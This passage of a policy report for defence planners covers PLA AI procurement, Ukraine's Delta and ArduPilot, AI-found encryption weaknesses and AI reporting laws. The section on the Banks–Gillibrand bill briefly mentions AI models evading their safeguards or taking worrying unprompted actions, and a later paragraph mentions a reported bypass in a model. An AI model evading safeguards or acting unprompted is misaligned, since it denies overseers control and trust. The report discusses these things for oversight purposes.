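A companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years, which the PLA issues before it awards contracts. It found the PLA pursuing AI for all domains of warfare, including tools to support decisions and to combine data from different sensors. Requests describe products in more detail than award notices do, but they show what the PLA wants, which may not exist yet. Many requests have short deadlines that suit quick and fairly cheap experiments, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

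A planner can follow a project from request to contract award, then look elsewhere for signs of delivery, such as an exercise, a training manual or a repeat order. Until such signs appear, the documents justify watching the project but not buying equipment to counter it.

A single notice can also help an official decide whether to grant an export licence. Most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the study are not under US sanctions, so the official might not find the applicant on any list. But a notice showing that the applicant has sold a drone control system to the PLA is strong evidence of a military connection, even if the system never worked.

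### How a rival could hide

A company that wanted to deceive Epoch AI's analysts could put its cooling equipment out of sight. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Hiding the cooling equipment gets harder as chips pack more power into the same space. A company could also spread its chips over many sites below 100 MW, but it would lose some of the advantage of training in one place. Renting compute abroad under another company's name is probably the easiest method, but the foreign owner could cut off access or keep records of the work.

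Huawei's production limits how many of its chips could be hidden inside China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Even if the older 910Bs were as good as the 910Cs, all of them together would come to about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, roughly the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI also calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. A hidden site full of Huawei chips could therefore exist, but a hidden Chinese lead built on them is very unlikely. This limit doesn't apply to smuggled Nvidia chips, which would not show up in Huawei's sales.

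A company could also make a site look larger than it is. It might put cooling towers on a half-empty building and leave the fans running, so that analysts would see the usual signs of a building full of chips. Thermal images could reveal this, since a half-empty building gives off less heat than a full one. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images taken by drones, but flying a drone over a Huawei campus would be difficult, so this check probably falls to governments with suitable satellites.

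The PLA could hide its purchases more easily. It could classify more contracts, buy through companies with no visible connection to the real supplier, or give projects uninformative names. Some notices already use such names, including "a Certain Type of UAV" (a drone) and "a Certain Model Algorithm". But Beijing wants civilian companies to compete for defence work, and complete secrecy would prevent them from bidding for contracts they hadn't heard of. The 2,857 notices name 3,789 different bidders.

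The PLA could still decide that secrecy is worth losing some competition among suppliers, especially now that foreign researchers have shown how much its notices reveal. If the number of notices then fell suddenly, planners couldn't tell whether the PLA was buying less AI or publishing less about it. Defence ministries should save copies of the notices as they appear, since even the CSET collection lacks a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023.

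## Volunteer and open-source software in Ukraine's war

Contract notices don't list software that nobody sold, such as the early versions of two of the best-known programs in Ukraine's war with Russia. Volunteers started Delta, which shows Ukrainian forces where the enemy is. Hobbyists started ArduPilot, an autopilot that guided the drones in an attack on Russian bombers in June 2025.

### How Delta reached the army

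Delta came from Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group founded in 2014, according to Shephard Media's *Ukraine taps into its citizens for ISTAR information*. Its members flew drones to gather intelligence and needed a way to share what they saw. Their first product was a digital map of enemy positions for soldiers in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* dates the start of the work to 2016. *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) for the French institute Ifri, dates Delta itself to 2017, after some earlier experiments.

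In 2016 some of the volunteer developers joined the armed forces and formed a unit, A2724, which developed the first version of Delta, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. The army later disbanded the unit, and an innovation centre that the defence ministry launched in 2021 succeeded it. A NATO trust fund paid for some of the early development, and Delta passed a NATO compatibility test in 2019. Even so, Kostiuk and colleagues describe a system with little institutional reach and no security accreditation before the full-scale invasion of 2022.

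After the invasion, Aerorozvidka set up a network of "situational centres", where staff combined reports from drones, satellites, cameras and reconnaissance units. CSIS later counted centres in eight cities along the front. Soldiers could open Delta's map on an ordinary phone or tablet, so units could start using it without waiting for special equipment. Some brigades adopted it much faster than others, and soldiers often had to send screenshots to move information between Delta and other programs.

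Soldiers were using Delta in combat long before it was officially approved. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence dates Delta's first battlefield success to the defence of Kyiv in early 2022. The ministry authorised the system in 2023, when its innovation centre took over from Aerorozvidka. In July 2024 Delta passed an independent security check, according to BRDO's *The Ukrainian DELTA combat system has successfully passed a cyber security check* (2024). The order to use it at every level of the forces came only in August 2025, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*. Even then, the defence intelligence company Janes noted that it was unclear whether Delta would become the main command system, because many units also liked Kropyva, a volunteer-built program for artillery.

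CSIS found that innovation sped up after the takeover, despite the usual government difficulties with hiring programmers, so the case does not show that ministries should leave volunteers alone. The volunteers' main advantage was that they started years before the ministry had a comparable product.

### What Delta's AI does

Most of Delta is ordinary software: a map, a chat service and a timetable that stops drone crews from jamming each other. The main AI function is Avengers, which the ministry's centre developed to find military equipment in video. *Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026) describes how it operates, based on an assignment with a US group assisting Ukraine.

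1. Drone crews stream live video to Vezha, a part of Delta that lets other units watch.
2. Avengers scans the streams and alerts an operator when it finds a probable vehicle.
3. The operator checks the image and classifies the object.
4. The operator publishes it to the map, with its coordinates, the time and the name of the user who reported it.
5. Any unit with permission can see it, and a commander with authority over the area can order an attack.

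Avengers saves people from watching thousands of hours of video, but it doesn't decide what to attack. In 2024 it detected about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, or roughly 52,000 a month, while military personnel entered more than 600,000 enemy objects a month into Delta. A detection isn't quite the same as a map entry, but the gap between the monthly figures suggests that people were still finding most of the targets.

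By August 2026 Avengers was analysing more than 100,000 video streams a month and finding 70% of enemy targets in them, according to the ministry's figures in InternetUA's *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою* (2026). This percentage leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't show how many of the system's alerts are correct. Suppose 100 enemy vehicles appear on video and the system finds 70 of them. If it also flags 30 tractors and shadows, 70% of its alerts are correct, but if it flags 630, only 10% are correct and operators will soon start ignoring it.

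The ministry also hasn't explained how it knows the total number of targets. If the total comes from people who reviewed the same video, it leaves out every vehicle that both they and the software missed, and the true share is below 70%. A foreign buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate and test the system on video from its own terrain.

### ArduPilot and Operation Spiderweb

ArduPilot is open-source software, so anyone can read, change and use its code. It began as a project to build an autopilot on cheap Arduino circuit boards. One of its founders, Chris Anderson, made an early prototype from a Lego kit and launched a website for amateur drone builders in 2007, according to It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*.

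On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used it to attack airbases as far away as Siberia. In Operation Spiderweb, which took 18 months to plan, agents smuggled drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on lorries. The drivers, who reportedly knew nothing of the plan, parked near the bases. The roofs then opened by remote control and the drones took off. Ukraine said it used 117 drones.

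Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that released footage showed Mission Planner, ArduPilot's control program. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* says each drone carried a small computer, a webcam and a modem that connected it to the Russian mobile phone network. Mobile networks delay a drone's response to its pilot's commands, which could easily make a small aircraft crash. To handle the delay, ArduPilot kept the drone level, at the right height and on course between commands.

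Ukrainian statements also credited AI, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

| Task | What probably did it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the drone stable | ArduPilot | A standard function, and footage of its control program |
| Flying to the airbase | ArduPilot, following set points on a map | The route was visible on screen |
| Steering into an aircraft | Human pilots | Janes' assessment, and SBU sources who described live remote control |
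| Continuing after losing signal | Unclear; ArduPilot can fly a stored route | An SBU statement crediting AI |
| Recognising an aircraft's weak points | Pilots, perhaps with AI assistance | CSIS's inference from the planning |

The SBU stated that some drones lost their signal and carried on "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", according to Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*. Ordinary autopilots have followed preplanned routes for years without AI that recognises targets. The SBU added that the warhead went off automatically after the drone reached a designated target, which could describe either image recognition or a simple contact fuse.

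CSIS considers AI-assisted targeting likely because Ukrainian teams had reportedly studied similar bombers in a museum and used them to train image-recognition software. Photographs and footage show that planners had marked the bombers' weak points and that drones hit them. A well-briefed pilot with a camera could also have hit those points, and CSIS acknowledges that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike.

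Other evidence from the time suggests that humans piloted the drones. The day after the attack, Stepanenko (2025) reported in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither side was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. In early 2024, footage showed a Russian Lancet drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving into a pile of debris. AI may have helped some of the Spiderweb drones, since a parked bomber is a far easier target than a moving vehicle, but the attack is poor evidence that AI could replace pilots.

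The technology has advanced since then. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026), the ministry describes drones that navigate by landmarks, recognise a radar or missile launcher and adjust their own dive. By August 2026 the ministry counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use, according to УНН's *Более 70 систем с искусственным интеллектом помогают Силам обороны поражать цели*. A planner should judge these claims on evidence from 2026 and not treat Spiderweb as an early demonstration of these capabilities.

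The damage was also smaller than the first reports suggested. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but Janes compared video with satellite images and concluded that the attack had destroyed 12, damaged two and possibly damaged eight more. Even at the lower count, the drones cost at most about $10,000 for each aircraft destroyed, based on CSIS's price of $600 to $1,000 per drone. That figure excludes the lorries, the explosives and 18 months of secret work.

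### What a planner could have seen beforehand

ArduPilot's code was public for years before the attack, so anyone could have learned from it that a cheap drone could follow a stored route and stay stable over a poor connection. According to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*, Ukraine had also used ArduPilot in earlier attacks. These facts were enough to justify asking whether small drones could reach parked bombers, and whether hangars or better control of mobile networks would stop them.

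They contained no sign of the lorries. CSIS attributes the success mainly to reconnaissance, organisation and logistics, none of which would appear in a public code archive. Planners can use open-source software to anticipate a type of attack, but hardly ever a particular attack.

The signs were clearer for Delta. By 2019 its developers had taken it to two international exercises, Sea Breeze and Rapid Trident, as well as the NATO test. An observer applying the National Research Council's levels could have recorded Delta as a working prototype at least two years before the full-scale invasion.

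Developer forums and crowdfunding can give earlier but less reliable signs. A forum question about controlling a drone through a mobile network might come from a soldier, a farmer or a student. A completed purchase is better evidence than an appeal for money. In August 2022 the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, paid for the armed forces to use a radar satellite from the company ICEYE, a purchase that an analyst who followed only government budgets would have missed.

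Download and contributor counts are easy to collect, but they predict military use poorly. The SBU needed only one copy of ArduPilot to install it on all 117 drones, while a school robotics club might download it 30 times. Delta wouldn't appear in public download figures at all, since only authorised users can get it. Contributor counts include people who develop the software but may have no part in its military use. ArduPilot, for example, has had important contributions from France, Brazil, Japan, Australia and Britain, but this doesn't show who uses it on armed drones.

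How soldiers use a program is much better evidence of its military value than the number of downloads. The best signs are that units use it without being ordered to, somebody trains new users, and developers quickly fix the problems frontline soldiers complain about. Delta's developers issued more than 30 releases in 2022. A battalion of the Territorial Defence Forces built Vezha for its own use before the ministry added it to Delta. Another program, Armor, helps crews coordinate indirect fire. Kostiuk and colleagues cite an account of more than 15,000 trained users and a goal of cutting coordination time from over 25 minutes to between five and seven.

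The same signs apply to Russia, where volunteers also pioneered much of the work on drones and AI. Stepanenko reports that the Kremlin has since stopped some groups from visiting the front and restricted their fundraising, and expects this to slow innovation. The restrictions may also leave fewer public traces for foreign analysts.

### How Ukraine finds and funds developers now

Brave1, a Ukrainian government platform for defence technology, connects developers with funding and with military units that can test their work, so Ukraine no longer relies on volunteers to bring finished products. In late May 2025 a Ukrainian start-up reported the first autonomous trial missions of its GOGOL-M "mothership", a large drone that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres. Three days later the minister for digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Brave1 had created and battle-tested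 a mothership with the same range and load. The start-up and Fedorov were probably describing the same aircraft. Planners who track such announcements should take care not to count one project twice.

The ministry also offers developers battlefield data that they could not easily buy. In August 2026 it opened Avengers Labs, a platform where Ukrainian defence companies can train AI on 5 million labelled battlefield images, most of them from Delta. The images show targets including tanks, air defences, infantry and drones. To get access, companies apply, pass vetting and sign a licence. This is probably the cheapest part of Ukraine's approach for other countries to copy, because any army that keeps and labels its exercise footage can offer a smaller version.

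Foreign partners now pay for some of the work too. In November 2026 Germany signed a letter of intent to use Delta and help develop it (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA*, 2026). Germany will not receive Ukraine's combat data, and the two countries have yet to agree the technical and legal terms. Other countries are on a waiting list (Allison, *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*, 2026).

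None of this has removed the shortages. In 2025 Stepanenko listed too little investment and computing power, and too few AI specialists. Government bodies also competed with one another for resources.

### The limits of relying on such software

An army that downloads ArduPilot has no contract with anyone, so if an update makes its drones drift off course, nobody has to fix the fault by a certain date or pay for the losses. The army can hire a company to support the software or employ its own programmers, and it should include that cost when it compares a free program with a paid one.

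The people who maintain the code may also dislike how it is used. After Spiderweb, ArduPilot's co-creator Jason Short wrote, "I just wanted to make flying robots" (Hamill, 2025, *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*). Short was expressing surprise more than protest. But a maintainer who did object could refuse to fix a military user's problem or add a feature the user needed. The army could keep using its existing copy, so an objection would be less damaging than a company cutting off an online service.

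The security of open-source software is harder to judge. In an interview with Hamill, Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-source organisation OpenUK, argued that public code is easier to trust because many people can find its flaws. Brock's job is to promote open source, and the argument holds only if enough competent people check the code. An enemy can also search the code for flaws, or submit a change that seems helpful but contains a hidden weakness. A ministry can reduce the risk by freezing a version it has checked, but it then has to decide which later fixes to accept.

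Private code doesn't solve all of these problems. Soldiers often open Delta on personal or donated phones, which an enemy may be able to break into. The developers built a protected area for military apps that can be wiped remotely if a phone goes missing, but using it was voluntary at the time of CSIS's study.

Brock pointed out that Russia could use ArduPilot just as Ukraine did, because open-source licences don't restrict who uses the code or why. Any advantage has to come from what an army adds to the software. Ukraine has added 5 million labelled images and trained operators, which Russia can't get by downloading the code.

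### How far a non-profit can go with AI models

A few volunteers with laptops can write mapping software or an autopilot, but training a large AI model takes far more compute, which few non-profit organisations can afford. The best-known exception is the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which developed OLMo 3.1 Think 32B. The institute publishes its models' training data and code as well as their weights, so a ministry could check what went into a model and retrain it.

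At two bytes each, the model's 32 billion weights take up about 64 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one Nvidia H100 chip. So a headquarters could run the model on a single server with no internet connection, perhaps to summarise reports.

But the open-weight models that came closest to the frontier in 2026 were from companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Planners should therefore expect volunteers and non-profits to produce useful applications and moderately capable models, and companies to produce the strongest models. Delta followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Volunteers drew the map, and the ministry's centre built Avengers after the war had produced enough video to train it.

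## The December 2026 encryption findings and duties to report

Anyone can download and examine ArduPilot or OLMo, but outsiders usually learn what an unreleased model can do only if the company that trained it tells them. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had informed the US government first.

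Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are quick to set but extremely slow to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers instantly, but would need an impractically long time to recover the primes from their product. The widely used RSA method depends on this difficulty, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards based on other mathematics.

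The newly found weaknesses are in the mathematics of the encryption methods. Software makers can't patch them as they would a faulty program, so people who rely on a weak method have to replace it.

### How the news came out

The first public sign came on 2 December, when the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of the US government's most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and named neither the companies nor the methods. Edoardo Persichetti, an academic who has researched cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite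 rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Britain confirmed the story a day later. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The NCSC had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. Questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

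This confirmation is useful because the NCSC has no AI to sell. But it may rest entirely on the American briefing, so planners shouldn't count the British and American statements as independent unless they know that British mathematicians checked the result. Allies without a similar channel to the NSA presumably learned of the discovery from the news.

When the companies came forward on 5 December, they still withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody outside can check this without the dates. The government might have had anywhere from a few days to several months to prepare its warning.

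### The lattice papers and an earlier clue

Many readers confused this news with papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. Those papers concern lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, and describe a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. Whitehouse said the new discovery was "not in the same ballpark", and Anthropic and OpenAI also say the two are unrelated.

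A planner who confuses the lattice results with the secret findings could make the wrong decision. A practical attack on lattices would be a reason to delay the move to the new standards, while the secret findings are a reason to hurry. Anthropic said that its lattice results had no practical consequences for today's systems, although they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", as Matishak and Martin report. NIST remains confident in its standards. The sensible response is to adopt the standards, but to buy equipment whose cryptography can be changed again without new hardware.

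Attentive analysts had some warning in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish both. On the National Research Council's scale, the attacks would have justified putting AI codebreaking under Technology Watch four months before the NSA's warning.

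### Acting without knowing which method is weak

Secrecy led to a lot of guessing, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the main theories. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had heard from a source that a common elliptic curve called P-256 was broken. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the attack might work against 256-bit elliptic curves on ordinary computers. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been in a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

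None of this is confirmed. The guidance includes instructions to find and remove several methods, but it doesn't describe them as broken, and the NSA doesn't currently approve any of them for national security systems anyway. Still, Valsorda's reasoning shows why it is hard to keep only part of a discovery secret, since advice about what to replace first may also help an attacker work out where to look.

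Planners can make some decisions without knowing the answer. A rule associated with the cryptographer Michele Mosca compares three periods:

information is at risk if x + y > z

Here x is how long the information must stay secret, y is how long it will take to replace the old cryptography, and z is the time until an adversary can break it. Suppose details of a submarine must stay secret for 25 years and replacement takes five. The last message sent by the old method must then stay secret until year 30. If an adversary records it and has a working attack by year 15, they can read it 15 years too early. The NSA warns, in an announcement quoted by Tsai, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The December findings probably reduce z, though nobody outside knows by how much. Planners can reduce y but can do little about z.

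Soghoian warns that a rushed replacement will be more expensive than a planned one and can take important systems down. A US executive order signed in June requires agencies to protect the keys of their most important systems by 2030 and the digital signatures by 2031, while the NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch several years from now but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

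The companies' timetable is better evidence of concern than their reassurances, because they know what the weakness is and migrating early costs them money. A navy can't copy the date, since a company can update its own servers much more easily than a navy can replace radios on ships at sea. But a ministry can change its purchasing rules at once to stop buying equipment it will soon have to replace, and then migrate the systems that carry the secrets it must keep longest.

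### What tests of public models leave out

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, most of them anonymous. Some want the companies to stop training new models, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. But there is public evidence for the basic claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. The encryption announcement came eleven days after the article.

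Nobody has published a measurement of the gap between companies' internal and public models, but CAISI's scale allows a rough estimate of how much it could matter. The best American models were gaining nearly 60 points a month on that scale, where a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. At that rate, an internal model six months ahead of the company's public one would have about seven times the odds of solving a given task. If the public model solved the task 20% of the time, the internal one would solve it about 65% of the time. A tester with access only to the public model would probably conclude that the task was still too hard for AI to do reliably.

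The gap may also grow. Mills reports that people within both companies are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. The voluntary process in Executive Order 14409 counts its access period back from a planned release, so a model with no planned release might never enter it. Planners should be especially wary of relying on public tests when a company has gone months without releasing a major model. Its progress could have slowed, but it could also have a new model that is too dangerous to sell.

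### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, US senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require some AI companies to report to the Department of Defense. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the bill would work.

1. **It covers large suppliers.** A company would have to report if it had AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more and met some further conditions.
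2. **Companies describe their security.** They would have to disclose who has access to the weights and training, how they protect their models, and any suspected sabotage or theft. They would also report past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took worrying actions without prompting.
3. **They certify the information at least every 90 days.** Each company would confirm that its earlier answers were still accurate and complete.
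4. **They report national security incidents within 72 hours.** Theft of a model's weights is one example. Defence contractors already have to report many cyber incidents within 72 hours, so the deadline would be familiar.
5. **They report material vulnerabilities in the model within seven days.** The same deadline applies to worrying behaviour. It runs from the day the company discovers that the problem is material, meaning serious enough to matter.

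The question about weights is probably the most useful for counterintelligence. An employee who copies the weights takes the whole model, so investigators would want to know quickly how many people could have done it. The answers would also help a foreign spy decide whom to recruit, so the department would have to guard them closely.

The $100 million threshold could apply to a contract's maximum value or to the money spent under it. In 2025 the department signed contracts with four frontier AI companies for "up to" $200 million each. All four would qualify based on maximum value, but a company with $40 million of orders would not qualify based on spending. Anthropic might fall outside the bill because the department left it out of a new round of agreements in May 2026.

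The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October. Even if it had become law the next day, the defence secretary would have had 180 days, until April 2027, to write the regulations. These could easily have come too late for the December 2026 encryption findings.

### The 2023 order and California's SB 53

An earlier federal rule, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, used compute to decide who had to report. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of certain safety tests. Until NIST issued guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether a model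 could discover software flaws and build ways to exploit them. The Commerce Department proposed a system of quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A compute threshold has the advantage of applying before a model is released, and a company can tell in advance whether it will cross it. But the threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later (10²⁶ ÷ 3³), far below the threshold. At the fastest rate, it would take about 5 × 10²⁰.

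This is a bigger problem for tracking smaller developers than leading ones, which have tended to use efficiency gains to build stronger models. A training threshold also ignores the compute a company uses after training. Barnett points out that letting a model work longer on a problem can increase its ability without more training.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ compute threshold. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All developers above the compute threshold must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent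 danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer subject to the strictest rules.

The duty to report on internal use is important because it covers models that customers never see. However, the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include helping someone make a biological weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

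### Limits on spying on American companies

The NSA has to wait for a company in San Francisco to tell it about a new model because US law treats domestic and foreign targets very differently. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential directive on intelligence since 1981, counts a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Intelligence agencies may collect information about US persons only for listed purposes and under procedures that the attorney general has approved. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of US persons.

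Wiretapping is even more tightly limited. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an agency that wants to tap an American company's communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes generally needs a court order, for which it must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. An American laboratory that has made an important mathematical discovery does not meet that test.

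Agencies can still read what a company publishes and accept what it volunteers. The FBI can investigate a suspected foreign spy on the company's staff. The government can also demand information openly through a law, a subpoena or the terms of a contract, and duties to report are one form of such a demand. Without them, the Department of Defense could have better intelligence about an unreleased Chinese model than about an American one, since National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 orders agencies to study foreign AI and they may use espionage to do so.

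### Whether the rules would have revealed the findings

Suppose each rule had been fully in force in autumn 2026.

| Rule | Would it have covered the models? | Would it have revealed the findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | OpenAI's probably, Anthropic's perhaps not | Probably not |
| 2023 order, with quarterly reports | Yes, if training used more than 10²⁶ operations | Possibly, but up to several months later |
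| California's SB 53 | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not |

The Banks–Gillibrand bill probably would not have required anyone to report the encryption findings, because it concerns security risks that arise from the contractors' own practices. Its seven-day deadline applies to a material vulnerability in OpenAI's model, not to one that the model finds in other people's cryptography. The discovery was also not unprompted behaviour, since the researchers were deliberately testing the models. If a spy had stolen the model that found the weaknesses, however, the 72-hour deadline would have applied.

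The 2023 order comes closest to requiring a report. A company might have had to include the findings among its test results, although a lawyer could have argued that a mathematical weakness isn't a software flaw. Because the reports were quarterly, a discovery made in early July might not have reached the government until October. SB 53 is better suited to revealing that a company is worried about its internal models than to revealing a particular discovery. In this case nobody was hurt and no model had attacked anything by itself. Any report would also have gone to a state emergency office, which may pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't have to.

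Voluntary reporting therefore probably worked better here than any of the three rules would have. That counts in its favour, but outsiders would not know if another company had found something similar and kept quiet.

Anthropic and OpenAI also had unusually good reasons to report their findings. Their own systems needed new cryptography, and they couldn't make everyone else switch without the government's help. A company would have less reason to volunteer that its model can help design a weapon, or that its security had failed. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report from November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers expect voluntary sharing to become inadequate as transparency gets more expensive for companies. They recommend that the government prepare a plan for compulsory reporting and testing in case that happens. The encryption case is a reason to write that plan carefully, since a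 bad rule could produce a lot of paperwork and still miss the next discovery.

### The price of an earlier warning

A rule aimed at this kind of case would make companies report dangerous discoveries by their models, as well as problems with the models. It could give planners weeks or months of extra warning, which would be very useful because replacing cryptography takes years. But a written explanation of how to break common encryption would be one of the most valuable documents a spy could steal. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings even inside the companies. A rule that sent the full details to a contracts office could do more harm than a delay in reporting them.

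The company could reduce the risk by splitting its report in two. Within a few days, it would disclose roughly what kind of system was affected and how serious the problem was. A few cleared specialists would then examine the details in person. Most defence planners need only the first part, because it is enough to begin listing the equipment that uses the affected type of cryptography.

It also matters who receives the report. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so a new weakness may be useful to it until someone fixes it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and argues that the government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws favours secrecy. That procedure probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics. Whitehouse says the discovery is new, but this is only weak evidence that the NSA didn't know, since a British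 official might not know everything the agency has found. The NSA chose to warn people in December, but requiring companies to report to a second body as well, such as CISA, would make it harder for the NSA to keep the next weakness secret.

Companies may respond to any duty by reporting as little as they can. Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, the seven days begin only when a company discovers that a problem is material, so it could put off deciding whether it is. Companies have some reason to delay, because Amazon's report of a bypass in Anthropic's Fable 5 led to export controls within three days. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses because they test what their models can do in cryptography before releasing them. A company could skip those tests and have nothing to report, so a duty to disclose results works properly only alongside a duty to run certain tests. Testing would account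 for most of the cost, since good tests take compute and the time of scarce experts, while certifying a form every 90 days is cheap for a company with a $100 million contract.

Employees provide another check. Egan and colleagues want Congress to strengthen protection for AI whistleblowers, and SB 53 already protects some staff who report serious dangers. More than two dozen people were willing to talk to Mills about unreleased models. If they had a safe way to speak to a cleared official, a defence ministry might hear about such models before a journalist does.

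Without waiting for Congress to act, ministries could add a clause to their own contracts requiring a supplier to tell a named official if any of its models, released or not, finds a weakness in systems the ministry uses. American officials could probably enforce such a clause, but allied officials might find it less reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when, and a supplier in that position may not feel free to warn a foreign customer until it agrees.

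## The Pentagon's AI futures committee and the use of forecasts

Even a timely report from a supplier describes only what a model can already do. Planners who order major equipment also have to guess what models will be able to do when that equipment enters service years later. OpenAI replaced its leading model twice between July and November 2026, while the first Columbia-class submarine will take eleven years to build. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has called the acquisition of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow", according to the Brennan Center, a New York policy institute.

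Extending current trends over five years gives absurd answers. If the best American models kept improving at the rate CAISI measured, their odds of solving a given task would rise by a factor of about 400 million. A planner can conclude only that today's tests would be far too easy by then.

### What Congress asked for

In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to order the Department of Defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The law names eleven other members: the deputy heads of the armed services and the National Guard, the under secretaries for purchasing, research, intelligence and finance, and the chief digital and AI officer. In November the department renamed the chief digital and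 AI officer's office the "Super Intelligence Office" without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

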